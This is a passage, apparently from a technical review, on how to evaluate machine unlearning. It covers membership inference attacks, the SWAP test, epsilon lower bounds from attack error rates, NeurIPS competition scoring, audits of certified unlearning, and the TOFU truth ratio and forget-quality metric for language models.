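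An attack can fail because its assumptions are wrong. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which edited models' scores have two separate peaks, but almost the same mean and variance as retrained models' scores. U-LiRA fits a bell curve to each set of scores, so the two curves nearly coincide and it is right only 58% of the time. Replacing the bell curves with kernel density estimates (smoothed histograms) raises accuracy to nearly 80%. For one real CIFAR-10 image, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%.

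Bell curves can also mislead far from the data. In the worked example, a model that gives the photograph 99% confidence has a score more than four standard deviations above either mean. The ratio then favours "retrained" by about 80 to 1, only because the retrained curve is wider.

The right target is not always 50%, because an attack can succeed even against a retrained model. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) notes that this can happen when the forget set and the never-seen examples contain different mixes of classes, since an attacker can then do well just by recognising the most common class in the forget set. Matching the class mixes fixes this problem.

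A badly calibrated attack produces false alarms even on a well-matched set. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, tested attacks on an original model and on one retrained without the forget set, which was a random 5% of the training data from the image dataset CIFAR-100. LiRA correctly labelled 97.4% of the forget set as training data for the original model, but it also gave that label to 69.5% of the forget set for the retrained model. The most accurate attack in that test still mislabelled 23.4% for the retrained model. A tester who expected either attack to label none of the forget set as training data for an edited model would reject a perfect edit.

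Subtracting the retrained model's score can still miss information that the edited model has kept. An attack might be right 60% of the time against the retrained model because the forgotten photographs happen to be easy to classify, and 60% of the time against the edited model because it retains information about a few hard ones. The difference would then be zero despite the retained information.

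### A game in which retraining scores zero

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, remove the effect of easy and hard examples by having them trade places. They define a game between a developer and an attacker:

1. A random split divides the data into a retain set R, a forget set F and a test set T, with F and T the same size.
2. The developer trains a model on R and F together, then edits it to remove F.
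3. The attacker receives the edited model and examples drawn either all from F or all from T, and guesses which.

The attacker's *advantage* is the absolute difference between how often they guess "removed" for examples from F and for examples from T, with each rate averaged over all possible splits before subtracting. The *unlearning quality* of an edit is 1 minus the largest advantage any efficient attacker can achieve.

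Averaging over every split is impractical, so Tu and colleagues propose the *SWAP test*, which uses two. The tester picks one split, measures the difference d₁, exchanges F and T, measures the difference d₂ in the same way, and computes

advantage = |d₁ + d₂| / 2.

Suppose F is one easy photograph and T is one hard photograph. Against a retrained model, an attacker guesses "removed" 90% of the time for the easy photograph and 40% of the time for the hard one, so d₁ is 50 percentage points. After the exchange, retraining still uses only R, so the models have the same distribution as before. The hard photograph now counts as removed and the easy one as never seen, so d₂ is −50 points. The two differences cancel, so the advantage is exactly zero, however biased the attacker is.

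Now suppose the edit leaves a trace that raises the rate for a removed photograph from 90% to 95% if it is the easy one and from 40% to 60% if it is the hard one. Then d₁ is 95 − 40 = 55 points, and d₂ is 60 − 90 = −30 points. The advantage is 12.5 points, the average of the 5-point and 20-point increases.

The exchange is essential because, without it, an attacker can exploit how the particular splits divided the data. Tu and colleagues prove that for almost any two overlapping random splits, some attacker has an advantage of 1 even against retraining.

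They tested seven procedures and an unedited model on CIFAR-10. The table compares unlearning quality with a more common score, 1 minus the AUC. The AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random removed image above a random never-seen one, so 1 minus the AUC is 0.5 when the attack does no better than guessing.

| Procedure | 1 − AUC | Unlearning quality |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.380 | 0.587 |
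| Fine-tuning the final layer | 0.247 | 0.574 |
| Retraining the final layer | 0.248 | 0.576 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.299 | 0.628 |
| SalUn | 0.268 | 0.689 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.325 | 0.709 |
| SSD | 0.244 | 0.888 |
| Full retraining | 0.488 | 0.993 |

On the common score, every edit looks worse than doing nothing and SSD looks worst, but SSD is the best of the edits on unlearning quality.

The quality figures are probably too high. No tester can try every attacker, so Tu and colleagues used a few existing attacks that judge one example at a time. The unedited model's score of 0.587 means that the best of these attacks was right only about 71% of the time, even though the model had forgotten nothing. SSD still left the attacker with about a quarter of the advantage it had against the unedited model.

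A perfect score would not establish that the edited model matches a retrained one either. The game compares examples with each other, so an edit that replaced every model with random weights would score 1. The result for retraining shows that every faithful edit passes the exact test, but it does not show that every edit that passes is faithful.

The SWAP test takes little compute by the standards of this field. It needs two original models, an edited version of each, and repeats to average out the effect of the random seed, but no retrained models. However, the tester must train the original models on chosen splits, so the result describes the editing procedure, not a model that a developer has already released.

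### Testing privacy and the match separately

Naderloui and colleagues run both comparisons on the same shadow models in a method they call RULI. For each example, they collect scores from edited models that removed it, edited models that never saw it, and unedited models that never saw it. One likelihood ratio compares the first two groups to measure privacy. The other compares the first and third groups to measure how well the edit imitates retraining. RULI uses kernel density estimates instead of bell curves.

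RULI also changes which examples the attacker targets. Models barely memorise most images, so the attacker's average success on random images is a poor measure of the risk to the most vulnerable people. Naderloui and colleagues first used ordinary LiRA to find the images that models memorise most, then combined them with barely memorised images in the forget set. The table shows the attacker's average accuracy over ten runs on CIFAR-10.

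| Edit | Forget set | Comparison of examples | Comparison of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | Random images of one class | 51.7% | 65.6% |
| ℓ1-sparse | Mixed, with memorised images | 54.4% | 81.1% |
| SCRUB | Random images of one class | 53.3% | 65.1% |
| SCRUB | Mixed, with memorised images | 65.5% | 67.4% |

For the mixed sets, the comparison of examples covers only the memorised images. A good privacy score is little evidence that a model matches a retrained one, as the second row shows most clearly. An outsider with access to an ℓ1-sparse model can hardly tell which images it has forgotten, but the model's outputs on them are easy to distinguish from those of a model that never saw them.

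To save training runs, RULI uses a reference model trained without the example in question but with the rest of the forget set, so it only approximates a model retrained without the whole set. The difference may be small when the forget set is several hundred images out of tens of thousands, but it would grow with a larger or more uniform set.

Average accuracy understates the risk if an attacker can be sure about a few people. Naderloui and colleagues therefore also report the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, which is the share of removed examples that the attacker finds while wrongly flagging 1% of never-seen ones. Guessing would find 1%. These two rates can yield a lower bound on ε. Against SCRUB, U-LiRA found 1.1% of random images from one class and 8.6% of memorised images in the mixed set, while RULI found 11.8% of those memorised images. Most of the gain came from choosing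 better targets, not from the new likelihood ratio, and against ℓ1-sparse, U-LiRA did slightly better than RULI.

RULI used 90 shadow models in these experiments. Naderloui and colleagues estimate that testing 1,200 target images with RULI takes 36 times as much compute as training one shadow model, compared with about 270 times for their reimplementation of U-LiRA. Either method would take too much compute for a large language model trained from scratch, which is one reason other researchers look for tests that need no retrained model.

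### When the forget set is a whole class

A developer may want to remove an entire class, such as every automobile in CIFAR-10. The usual test checks that the edited model never predicts "automobile". A model retrained without that class never predicts it either, but assigns car images to other classes, most often "truck".

*Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) uses this tendency in a test called CMIA. An earlier version appears in Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's dissertation as MIA-NN, for "nearest neighbour". The tester uses test images to train a simple classifier that separates trucks from the other remaining classes by the model's raw score for "truck". The tester then applies the classifier to pictures of automobiles and records the share it labels as trucks. The tester chooses the class for which this share is highest in retrained models, in this case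 "truck".

The share was 90.1% for retrained models, with a standard deviation of about one point, and 6.5% for SalUn, which edits only the weights that matter most to the forget set. SalUn removed the label but also suppressed the resemblance to trucks, which the retrained model learns from trucks alone. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set reached 76.7%. A new edit from the same paper, built to reproduce a retrained model's answers, reached 83.6%, about six standard deviations below the retrained models.

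This test needs only one to three retrained models, because the share varies little between them. A share above or below theirs counts against a match. But the test applies only to whole classes, and it measures only one number about one neighbouring class. A developer who knows which number the tester will compute can train the model to produce it.

### An attacker who kept the original model

The attacks described so far use only the edited model. Someone who downloaded the model before the edit can compare the two versions, which makes membership far easier to infer. Fu and colleagues built an attack that uses both models' outputs to sort examples into removed, retained and never seen. It was right 95.6% of the time on the TinyImageNet dataset, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

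The edit in that case was exact unlearning by shards. The attack succeeded because the model's confidence in the removed images fell from the original version to the edited one, as expected when a model forgets. The success of an attack that uses both versions therefore reveals that someone asked for deletion, but it is not evidence that the edited model differs from a counterfactually trained one.

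*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* also gives the attacker the original model, but its test compares models, so retraining can pass it. The attacker has the training data, the forget set and the code for training and editing as well. They receive either an edited model or a "mirror" model, retrained without the forget set, and guess which it is. An edit achieves *computational unlearning* if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than chance.

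The paper builds two distinguishers, one from membership inference scores and one from the KL divergence between models' outputs, and uses them to tell edited ResNet-18 models from mirror models. This worked for all four edits tried on CIFAR-10, including one certified method.

This standard is stricter than (ε, δ)-indistinguishability. Suppose a model has one weight. Retraining gives a random value between 0 and 1, original training gives a random value between 1 and 2, and the edit subtracts 1. Edited and retrained models have identical distributions, so ε and δ are both zero. But an attacker who knows that the original weight was 1.37 can run the edit, get 0.37 and recognise the edited model. Every deterministic edit fails the standard for the same reason, unless training is also deterministic.

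Whether an edit should have to pass the test depends on what the developer claims. If the claim is that retraining could just as well have produced the released model, the model's link to the original does not matter. The link does matter if the developer wants to hide that an edit took place, and anyone can keep a copy of the original if its weights are public. It is hard to pass by adding noise. The paper proves that if an edit relies on differential privacy to pass, even against an attacker who sees only the model's outputs, the edited model is no more useful than an untrained one.

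### Which edit comes first depends on the attack

Hayes and colleagues found that the population attack and U-LiRA ranked edits similarly, and suggested that an attack that needs little compute might be enough to compare two methods. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) relies on this finding to justify testing its own additions to existing edits with only such attacks.

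Later results suggest that shortcut is unsafe. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, SSD ranked last among the edits under one score and first under another. Chen and colleagues compared two edits, SalUn and SFR-on, after removing either one class of CIFAR-100 or a random 5%, 10% or 50% of the training data. They trained many attacks on a retrained model and measured how much each attack's accuracy changed on the edited model. Which edit appeared closer to retraining depended on the attack. With the more accurate attacks, it was generally SFR-on when one class, 5% or 10% of the data was removed, and SalUn when 50% was removed.

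Both findings can be right. Hayes and colleagues' methods ranged from one that barely changed the model to two that removed most of the attacker's advantage, and almost any attack can tell those apart. But two good edits may differ by less than the attacks do, so a developer who tries a dozen attacks and reports one can choose which edit comes out ahead. Similarly, a developer who sets the equivalence margin after seeing the results can choose one that the model passes.

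The tester can guard against this by choosing the attacks in advance and first checking them on models for which the answer is known. A useful attack should find the forget set in the original model and do no better than chance at distinguishing one retrained model from another. The second check needs at least a few retrained models, even if the attack itself doesn't use any.

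## Turning distinguishing attacks into a bound on ε

A formal guarantee of (ε, δ)-indistinguishability limits how accurate any membership attack can be. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, for example, no attack can correctly tell edited models from retrained ones more than 73% of the time. If an attack reliably does better, the guarantee does not hold.

### From error rates to ε

Suppose an attacker looks at one model and labels it "edited" or "retrained". As in the competition report, a false positive is an edited model labeled "retrained", and a false negative is a retrained model labeled "edited". FPR and FNR are the rates of these errors.

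Let T be the set of models that the attacker calls edited. An edited model falls in T with probability 1 − FPR, and a retrained model does so with probability FNR. By the definition of (ε, δ)-indistinguishability,

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · FNR + δ, or FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ.

Applying the definition to the models outside T gives the mirror image:

FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ.

Solving both for ε gives the estimator that Triantafillou and colleagues adapted from a 2015 theorem on differential privacy:

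ε ≥ max{ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR)}.

With δ = 0, an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, the two terms are ln(0.9/0.2), or 1.50, and ln(0.8/0.1), or 2.08. If those rates are exact, ε is at least 2.08.

Because the estimator uses ratios, an attack with poor accuracy can still refute a claim. Suppose an attacker labels 5% of edited models as edited, but only 0.1% of retrained ones. The attacker is right just 52% of the time, but ε must be at least ln(0.05/0.001), or 3.9. Such evidence is sensitive to δ. At δ = 0.05, the numerator is zero and the attack gives no lower bound on ε.

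### Too few models, or no errors

A tester can only estimate the attack's error rates from a limited number of models. One error on 10 edited models and two on 10 retrained ones give an estimate of 2.08 for ε, but the true error rates could be much higher. To get a valid lower bound, the tester replaces each observed rate with the upper end of its confidence interval. The table uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, the standard exact intervals for a proportion, so that each bound holds with at least 95% confidence.

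| Models of each kind | Upper limit for FPR | Upper limit for FNR | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.445 | 0.556 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.176 | 0.292 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.120 | 0.226 | 1.86 |
| Unlimited | 0.100 | 0.200 | 2.08 |

If the attack makes no errors, the plain estimator divides by zero and gives infinity, but the bound computed from confidence limits stays finite. Unless n is very small, zero errors on n models of each kind give an upper limit of about 3.7/n for each error rate, and a bound of about ln(n/3.7). A perfect attack on 512 models of each kind shows only that ε is at least 4.9. With five of each kind, the upper limits are 0.52 and the bound is zero, even though every guess was right. Even a perfect attack would need about 1.8 billion models of each kind to give a bound of 20.

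A tester can also make an attack look stronger than it is by tuning it on the same models used to measure its errors. Suppose edited and retrained models have the same distribution of scores on a photograph, so the true ε is zero. The tester has 512 scores of each kind, tries every cut-off, and calls a model edited if its score is above the cut-off. If four of the five highest scores come from edited models, the cut-off just below those five catches 4 of the 512 edited models and 1 of the 512 retrained ones, which gives an estimate of ln 4, or 1.39. An excess of retrained models among the lowest scores can raise the estimate in the same way. An excess at least this large appears by chance at one end or the other for about a third of photographs. The tester can avoid this problem by choosing the cut-off on one set of models and counting errors on another.

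### The 2023 NeurIPS competition

The competition's organisers used this estimator to rank the entries. The original model sorted photographs of faces into ten age groups, and the forget set was about 2% of its training data. No person had photographs in both the forget set and the retain set. The organisers ran each entry 512 times on the same original model and compared the results with 512 retrained models.

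For each forgotten photograph, they recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct age group, rescaled as in LiRA. They then tried many attacks and kept the largest ε. Some attacks used a single cut-off, while others used two and assigned every score between them to whichever kind of model had the more tightly bunched scores. Two cut-offs were needed because the scores of one kind often bunched in the middle of the other's range, where no single cut-off separates them well.

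The organisers used the observed error rates without confidence limits. If both of an attack's error rates were zero, they set ε to infinity. If only one was zero, they discarded the attack, assuming that the zero came from having too few models. The largest finite estimate was therefore ln 511, or about 6.2. The organisers kept the attacks secret until the competition ended so that nobody could design an edit around them.

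*Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023) converts each photograph's ε into a score by dividing the range from 0 to 6.5 into 13 bins of width 0.5, numbered from 1. A photograph in bin n scores 2/2ⁿ. An ε below 0.5 therefore earns 1 point, an ε from 0.5 to 1 earns half a point, and each further bin halves the points again. For example, an ε of 2.08 is in bin 5 and earns 1/16. The later competition report gives the bin number as ε/0.5 rounded down, but the correct number is one higher, because the printed formula would start the bins at 0 and double every score.

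The forgetting score, F, is the average over the forget set. The organisers calculated the final score by multiplying F by two ratios of the edited models' accuracy to the retrained models' accuracy, one for the retain set and one for test data.

F is useful for ranking edits, but it is not an estimate of an edit's overall ε. The definition covers every outcome, so an edit's ε is at least as large as the ε of its worst photograph. An edit with an ε of 0.7 on every photograph has an F of 0.5. An edit with an ε of 0.3 on half of the photographs and 6 on the other half has almost the same F, although it leaves half of them easy to detect. The organisers considered using the largest ε instead, but worried that it would be too pessimistic and would barely separate the methods. Triantafillou and colleagues later compared twelve methods and found some photographs with estimates close to the maximum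 under all of them, so none of the methods could support a claim of a small ε for everyone who asked for deletion.

Several entries beat established methods on both F and the final score. But the entrants spent up to eleven weeks improving their edits against this score, while the organisers tuned the established methods over a small grid of settings. The entry with the highest F, Sebastian, reset the 99% of weights with the smallest magnitude and then trained on the retain set. The adjustment for accuracy lowered its score more than any other entry's.

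### Why the accuracy gap is a poor substitute

The most common measure in unlearning papers is the accuracy gap, the absolute difference between the edited and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues found that several methods with similar gaps had very different values of F. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set did badly on both measures. Its accuracy on the forget set was 93.6%, compared with 85.6% for retrained models.

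A small gap is easier to achieve than a high F because errors can cancel. An edited model that is too accurate on some people's photographs and not accurate enough on others' may have no gap. Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. If retrained models give a photograph's correct label 60% confidence and edited models give it 99%, both are right every time, but an attacker can easily tell them apart.

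### The cost of measuring ε

To put an error bar on F, a tester has to repeat the whole comparison. In the fullest version, Triantafillou and colleagues used 1,024 new models of each kind for each of 20 repetitions. They also tried ways of reusing models:

| Setup | Original models | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| New models for every repetition | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Resampling from a fixed pool | 8,192 | 8,192 |
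| Same models, with new edits each time | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| One original model, edited repeatedly | 1 | 1,024 |

The first three setups gave similar estimates of F and a stable ranking. The last, which the competition had used, underestimated an entry called Fanchuan, whose edit involved the least randomness. An edit with no randomness, for example, would turn one original model into 1,024 identical edited models. Two cut-offs just either side of their shared score would separate them from almost all the retrained models, so the edit would fail the test however well it worked across different original models.

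The estimates were also fairly robust to choosing cut-offs on the same models used to count errors. When Triantafillou and colleagues chose cut-offs on 1,024 models of each kind and counted errors on another 1,024, F rose somewhat for the methods they compared, but the ranking stayed the same. This supports the ranking, but it does not make the individual ε values valid lower bounds.

Even the least demanding setup takes about a thousand retraining runs, when the point of editing a model is to avoid retraining it once. That much computation is worthwhile only if a method tested once will behave similarly on new data. On a second dataset, of handwritten letters and digits, some of the best entries again beat established methods after light tuning, but the organisers found no settings that worked well for Fanchuan.

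*Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (Gu, He and Chen, 2025) proposes a faster measurement for each example. The method trains one model with the example and one without it, then runs many flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the image through both. This takes 88% less time than LiRA with hundreds of shadow models. However, it measures how a model's output varies with the image, not with the seed, which would require more than two models. The method may be adequate for finding vulnerable examples, but it gives weak evidence about whether two distributions of models match.

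Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) use the competition's score in *When unlearning is free* to check whether developers can save computation by leaving examples with little influence out of the forget set.

### An audit without retrained models

Sarmasarkar and colleagues avoid retraining altogether, and their method gives a lower bound with a stated confidence. The auditor sets aside a pool of candidate examples, divides it into m batches, and repeats the following steps:

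1. Choose half of the batches at random.
2. Train a model on the retain set and the chosen batches.
3. Edit the model to remove the chosen batches.
4. Guess from the edited model alone which batches were chosen. Name r/2 batches as chosen and r/2 as not chosen, and abstain on the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses.

If the edit leaves no trace of the choice, about half of the guesses will be right. To learn what traces look like, the auditor first does 50 or more practice runs in which the choice is known, and fits bell curves to the models' outputs, as in LiRA. If the curves fit badly, the guesses will be worse, but the bound will still be valid.

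The retrained model is the same whichever batches the auditor chose, because removing them always leaves the same retain set. Let X be the edited model after one choice, Y the edited model after another, and R the retrained model. Any outcome is at most e^ε times as likely for X as for R, and at most e^ε times as likely for R as for Y, so it is at most e^(2ε) times as likely for X as for Y. The auditor compares edited models only with one another, so the count of correct guesses gives a bound on 2ε, which the auditor halves to get a bound on ε.

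Suppose there are six batches. There are 20 ways to choose three of them, so a blind guess at the whole choice is right one time in 20. Sarmasarkar and colleagues prove that an auditor can do no better than

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19).

At ε = 1, this limit is 28%. If the auditor names the whole choice correctly in clearly more than 28% of runs, ε is greater than 1. With more batches, the proof uses the number of correct guesses, so the auditor doesn't need to get every guess right. An edit can make any count at most e^(2ε) times as likely as it would be by chance. The auditor reports the largest ε that the observed average rules out with 95% confidence.

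The halving can be avoided by comparing edited models with R directly. A retrained model has seen none of the candidate batches, so guesses based on it are right only by chance. For an edited model, the probability of getting, say, at least 2,000 of 3,000 guesses right is therefore at most e^ε times the probability of doing so by chance, plus δ. With thousands of batches, this argument would nearly double the reported bounds. It would also work for δ above zero. The published formula becomes useless for such δ when there are thousands of batches, even at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, so the published audit assumes δ = 0, although the guarantees it examines allow a small positive δ.

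The audit is stricter in one respect than most developers' claims. It fixes the starting weights and data order and reveals them to the auditor, so edited and retrained models must match for each such setting, not just on average over seeds. The two certified methods in the audit come with this guarantee. A heuristic edit without added noise has little randomness left once these choices are fixed, so it could fail the audit even if its edited models, taken over all seeds, had the same distribution as retrained ones.

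In another respect the audit is lenient. Like the SWAP test, it would pass an edit that reset every model to random weights.

### Results on images and text

The image experiments used a small network with about 55% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and a pool of 4,500 candidate images, with each image as its own batch. The pool was random in one version and shared at most one class with the retain set in another. The text experiments used a small network that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with the lines of 33 speaking roles as the candidate pool. Each bound for a heuristic edit took 60 runs of training and editing, each lasting up to an hour. The table gives the lower bounds on ε.

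| Edit | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Alternating ascent and descent | 100.6 | 0 | 13.2 |
| Hessian-based step plus noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

The bounds on ε are large because the auditor made 3,000 guesses in every run, and small traces of thousands of images add up. By the audit's formula, a bound of 80, which corresponds to a factor of e^80, means that about 66% of the guesses were right, and 142.5 means about 71%. For a single image, 66% accuracy corresponds to an ε of only about 0.7. The bounds therefore refute a claim that covers the whole forget set, but they do not show that any particular image is easy to identify.

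The results give another reason to distrust accuracy. In the version with separate classes, one of the edited models with a bound above 80 classified only 2.5% of the candidate images correctly. Its outputs still revealed which images it had trained on, even though it seemed to have forgotten those classes almost completely.

The Hessian-based edit uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would change without the forget set, then adds random noise. According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, its certificate assumes a convex loss, and this network's loss is not convex. They call the bound of 142.5 the clearest demonstration of the audit's value, because a developer might apply the edit to a neural network and cite a certificate that does not hold there. They set the noise directly instead of deriving it from a target ε, so the experiment does not test a particular certified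 value, but it does show that any certified ε below 142.5 would be wrong at this noise level. Ten times as much noise lowered the bound to 0.20 but also cut test accuracy from 51% to 19%.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also audited two edits whose certificates do apply to neural networks. Model clipping repeatedly shrinks the weights to a fixed size and adds noise, then fine-tunes on the retain set. Rewind-to-delete returns to an earlier checkpoint, trains from there on the retain set, and adds noise at the end. The audited bounds on ε for model clipping were zero at certified values of 1, 10 and 100,000, and those for rewind-to-delete were small.

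### Why a bound near zero proves little

Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe a sharp separation between certified and heuristic edits, but they used different tests for the two groups, and the test for certified edits could not have produced a large bound on ε. The direction of the difference is still plausible, since certified edits add noise designed to hide the forget set.

For certified edits, the auditor used six batches of 750 images and 100 test runs. Even if the auditor had identified the whole choice correctly in all 100 runs, the formula would have given a lower bound on ε of only about 3.2, so the audit could not have refuted a certificate of ε = 10, let alone ε = 100,000. A certificate of ε = 100,000 guarantees almost nothing anyway, because it lets an outcome become more likely by a factor with over 43,000 digits.

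The effect of batch size is clear from an experiment on a single heuristic edit, gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning:

| Images per batch | Number of batches | Highest bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 90.1 |
| 10 | 450 | 65.2 |
| 100 | 45 | 13.3 |
| 500 | 9 | 1.3 |

The edit is the same in every row. At 100 images per batch, the bound of 13.3 is the largest that the formula can give for 40 guesses in each of ten runs, so every guess must have been right. The bound fell because the largest value the test could give also fell. If the auditor had used only the largest batches, this edit would have looked almost as good as a certified one.

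The auditor used large batches to pool evidence from many images, because noise makes the trace of a single image too faint to detect. Pooling did not always help. In a version of model clipping with too little noise for a certificate, an auditor who judged batches of 750 one at a time got a bound on ε of only 0.112 after the first step of the edit.

Another problem with the rewind-to-delete result is that the original model had learned little, so it had little to forget. The noise the method requires grows exponentially with the length of training, so Sarmasarkar and colleagues trained only briefly, and the original model was about 4% accurate on 100 classes. Bounds near zero are also not unique to certified methods, since two of the heuristic results in the table are 0 and 0.17.

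### Loose proofs and weak audits

An audited ε can fall below the certified one because the attack is too weak to reveal the real ε, or because the proof is loose and the real ε is far below the certified value. To distinguish these causes, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used convex problems simple enough to allow a nearly ideal attack.

One audited model had a single weight and a cubic loss, and was edited with Sekhari and colleagues' Newton method. Another was a linear regression with random noise added to the trained weights. The auditor looked at the weights directly and compared editing out a forget set with running the same procedure with an empty forget set. This comparison removes the need to halve the bound. The auditor trained 50 models of each kind, fitted normal distributions to their weights, and drew 200,000 test points from those distributions. With that many points, even a perfect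 attack gives a bound on ε of only about 10.2.

| Certified ε | Audited bound, cubic loss | Audited bound, linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 10.2 (the maximum) |
| 800 | 10.2 (the maximum) | not tested |

These bounds are much closer to the certified values than those for neural networks, but at ε = 5 they are still 3 to 17 times smaller. Much of this gap comes from the proofs, which set the noise according to the largest possible distance between the edited and retrained weights. For the cubic loss, the actual distance was at most 22% of that limit, even after Sarmasarkar and colleagues searched for the settings that brought it closest to the limit. In a third problem, logistic regression, the distance was only 0.003% of the limit. The noise was therefore far larger than needed to hide the difference, and the audit gave a bound of zero.

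The same may be true of model clipping on CIFAR-100, whose real ε could be tiny despite a certificate of 100,000. But the convex audits had 200,000 test points and access to the weights. The audit of model clipping had only 100 runs and the models' outputs, so a tester would expect its result of zero whether the edit was very good or mediocre.

An audit can refute a guarantee but cannot confirm one, because only a proof whose assumptions hold can put an upper limit on ε. A low bound shows only that one auditor failed to find a difference in a certain number of runs, so a developer who reports one should also report the highest bound the test could have given.

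### Gaussian certifiability

Part of the difficulty is that (ε, δ) describes Gaussian noise poorly. Suppose retrained models have one weight that follows a bell curve, and edited models follow the same curve shifted by one standard deviation. In the far tails, the ratio between the two curves grows without limit, so no finite ε works with δ = 0. With a positive δ, many pairs work equally well, including (1, 0.127), (3, 0.0015) and (5, 0.0000006), so a developer can quote whichever sounds best.

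Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, describe the match by a *trade-off curve* instead. For each false positive rate α, the curve gives the lowest false negative rate that any attack can achieve. An edit is Gaussian certifiable if telling its models from the reference is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves of equal width whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. (The paper writes ε for this distance, though it is a different quantity from the ε above.) In symbols,

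FNR ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The shifted weight in the example has μ = 1 exactly, and needs no δ.

The curve also turns an attack into a bound. Solving for μ gives

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR).

For an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, this is 1.28 + 0.84, or 2.12. Confidence limits work as before, and the tester must still choose the attack before measuring its errors.

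When the definition fits the noise, an edit also needs less noise. Pandey and colleagues studied models with about as many parameters as training examples, where earlier proofs do not hold. Previous work on such models used a definition based on ε and concluded that even a single deletion takes at least two Newton steps to keep the model accurate. With the Gaussian definition, one step followed by Gaussian noise is enough. The result covers regularised models with convex losses, such as ridge and logistic regression, and compares the edit with the same reference as Sekhari and colleagues do. It does not certify edits to deep networks.

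## Language-model benchmarks with a single reference model

The NeurIPS competition compared each entry with 512 retrained models, but benchmarks for language models usually provide only one retrained model. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) considered and rejected the competition's approach because training hundreds of large language models costs too much.

The reference model is rarely trained from scratch. Benchmark designers usually take an already trained language model and fine-tune one copy on the full dataset, to serve as the original model, and another on the retain set alone, to serve as the reference. The test therefore covers only knowledge gained in fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues accept this limit deliberately because it lets them know exactly what data the model was exposed to. Success on such a benchmark doesn't show that the same edit could remove something learned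 in pretraining.

Some benchmarks have no reference model. One is WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) points out that WMDP applies edits directly to off-the-shelf models. A low score may show that an edit made a model safer, but it can't show that the model matches a retrained one.

### The truth ratio

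TOFU contains 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictional authors. GPT-4 generated these authors, so they should not appear in any model's pretraining data. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions).

For each question q, GPT-4 also wrote a paraphrase ã of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same style. The *truth ratio* compares how likely the model finds them:

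R = (average of P(â | q)^(1/|â|) over the five wrong answers â) / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|).

Here P is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and |a| is the answer's length in tokens. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers aren't penalized for their length.

One question is about the genre in which an author called Carmen Montenegro writes. The right answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers is romance. If the model assigns a per-token probability of 0.6 to the right answer and an average of 0.3 to the wrong ones, R is 0.5. A model that was never trained on text about her should favor the right answer less, so its ratio should be closer to 1.

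The paraphrase matters because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact words in the training data. The ratio also detects models that refuse to answer but have not forgotten, because it is computed from probabilities and not from the text that the model writes. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) told a model to refuse any question that resembled the forget set, and its truth ratios still showed that it had not forgotten the set.

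### From truth ratios to forget quality

The tester computes R for every question in the forget set, once with the edited model and once with the reference. Let F_U(x) be the share of questions on which the edited model's ratio is at most x, and F_R(x) the same share for the reference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|.

With n ratios from one model and m from the other, the test rejects at level α when

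D > √(½ · ln(2/α)) · √((n + m)/(nm)).

When both models answer the same n questions, this gives a p-value of roughly 2e^(−nD²). Maini and colleagues report this p-value as *forget quality* and read a high value as strong forgetting. Later papers treat anything above 0.05 as a match.

Turani and colleagues report a p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ for gradient ascent on the 200-question forget set and note that this is the lowest value the test can give. There are about 1.03 × 10¹¹⁹ ways to split 400 ratios into two groups of 200, and only two of them put one whole group above the other, so the smallest possible p-value is about 2/(1.03 × 10¹¹⁹). With 40 questions, the minimum is 1.9 × 10⁻²³. A method can therefore appear to fail 96 orders of magnitude worse on the larger set even though the distributions are completely separate on both.

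### A pass is easier with fewer questions

Maini and colleagues describe forget quality as a measure of confidence that the two distributions are the same. But it isn't based on an equivalence test, and a high p-value may only mean that there were too few questions to detect a difference. The table shows how much the number of questions affects the result.

| Authors forgotten | Questions | Gap needed for p < 0.05 | p-value for a gap of 0.15 |
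|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
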